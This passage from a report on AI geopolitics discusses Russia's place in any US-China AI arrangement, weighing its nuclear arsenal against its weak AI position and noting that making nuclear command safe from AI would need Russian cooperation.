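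Russia, by contrast, has no leading AI developer and little advanced computing power, but it has roughly 5,500 nuclear warheads, far more than China's 600 or so. Tewari (2026), in *Power of two, shadow of three, an order in flux*, thinks Russia's continuing importance complicates any bargain between Washington and Beijing. The former Indonesian deputy foreign minister Dino Patti Djalal told Lianhe Zaobao's forum that Putin had used the Shenzhen meeting to show that he was the equal of Xi and Trump, though Djalal thought Xi had gained most and Trump least.

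How much Russia matters depends on what a rule covers. The United States and China could limit the size of training runs on their own, as long as they kept advanced chips from Russia. Making nuclear command safe from AI would require Russia's cooperation, because a false warning from a Russian computer could start a war that destroyed all three countries. Zhao lists human control of nuclear weapons among the subjects the three leaders discussed in Shenzhen, and a group of two would exclude Russia, which has the most warheads.
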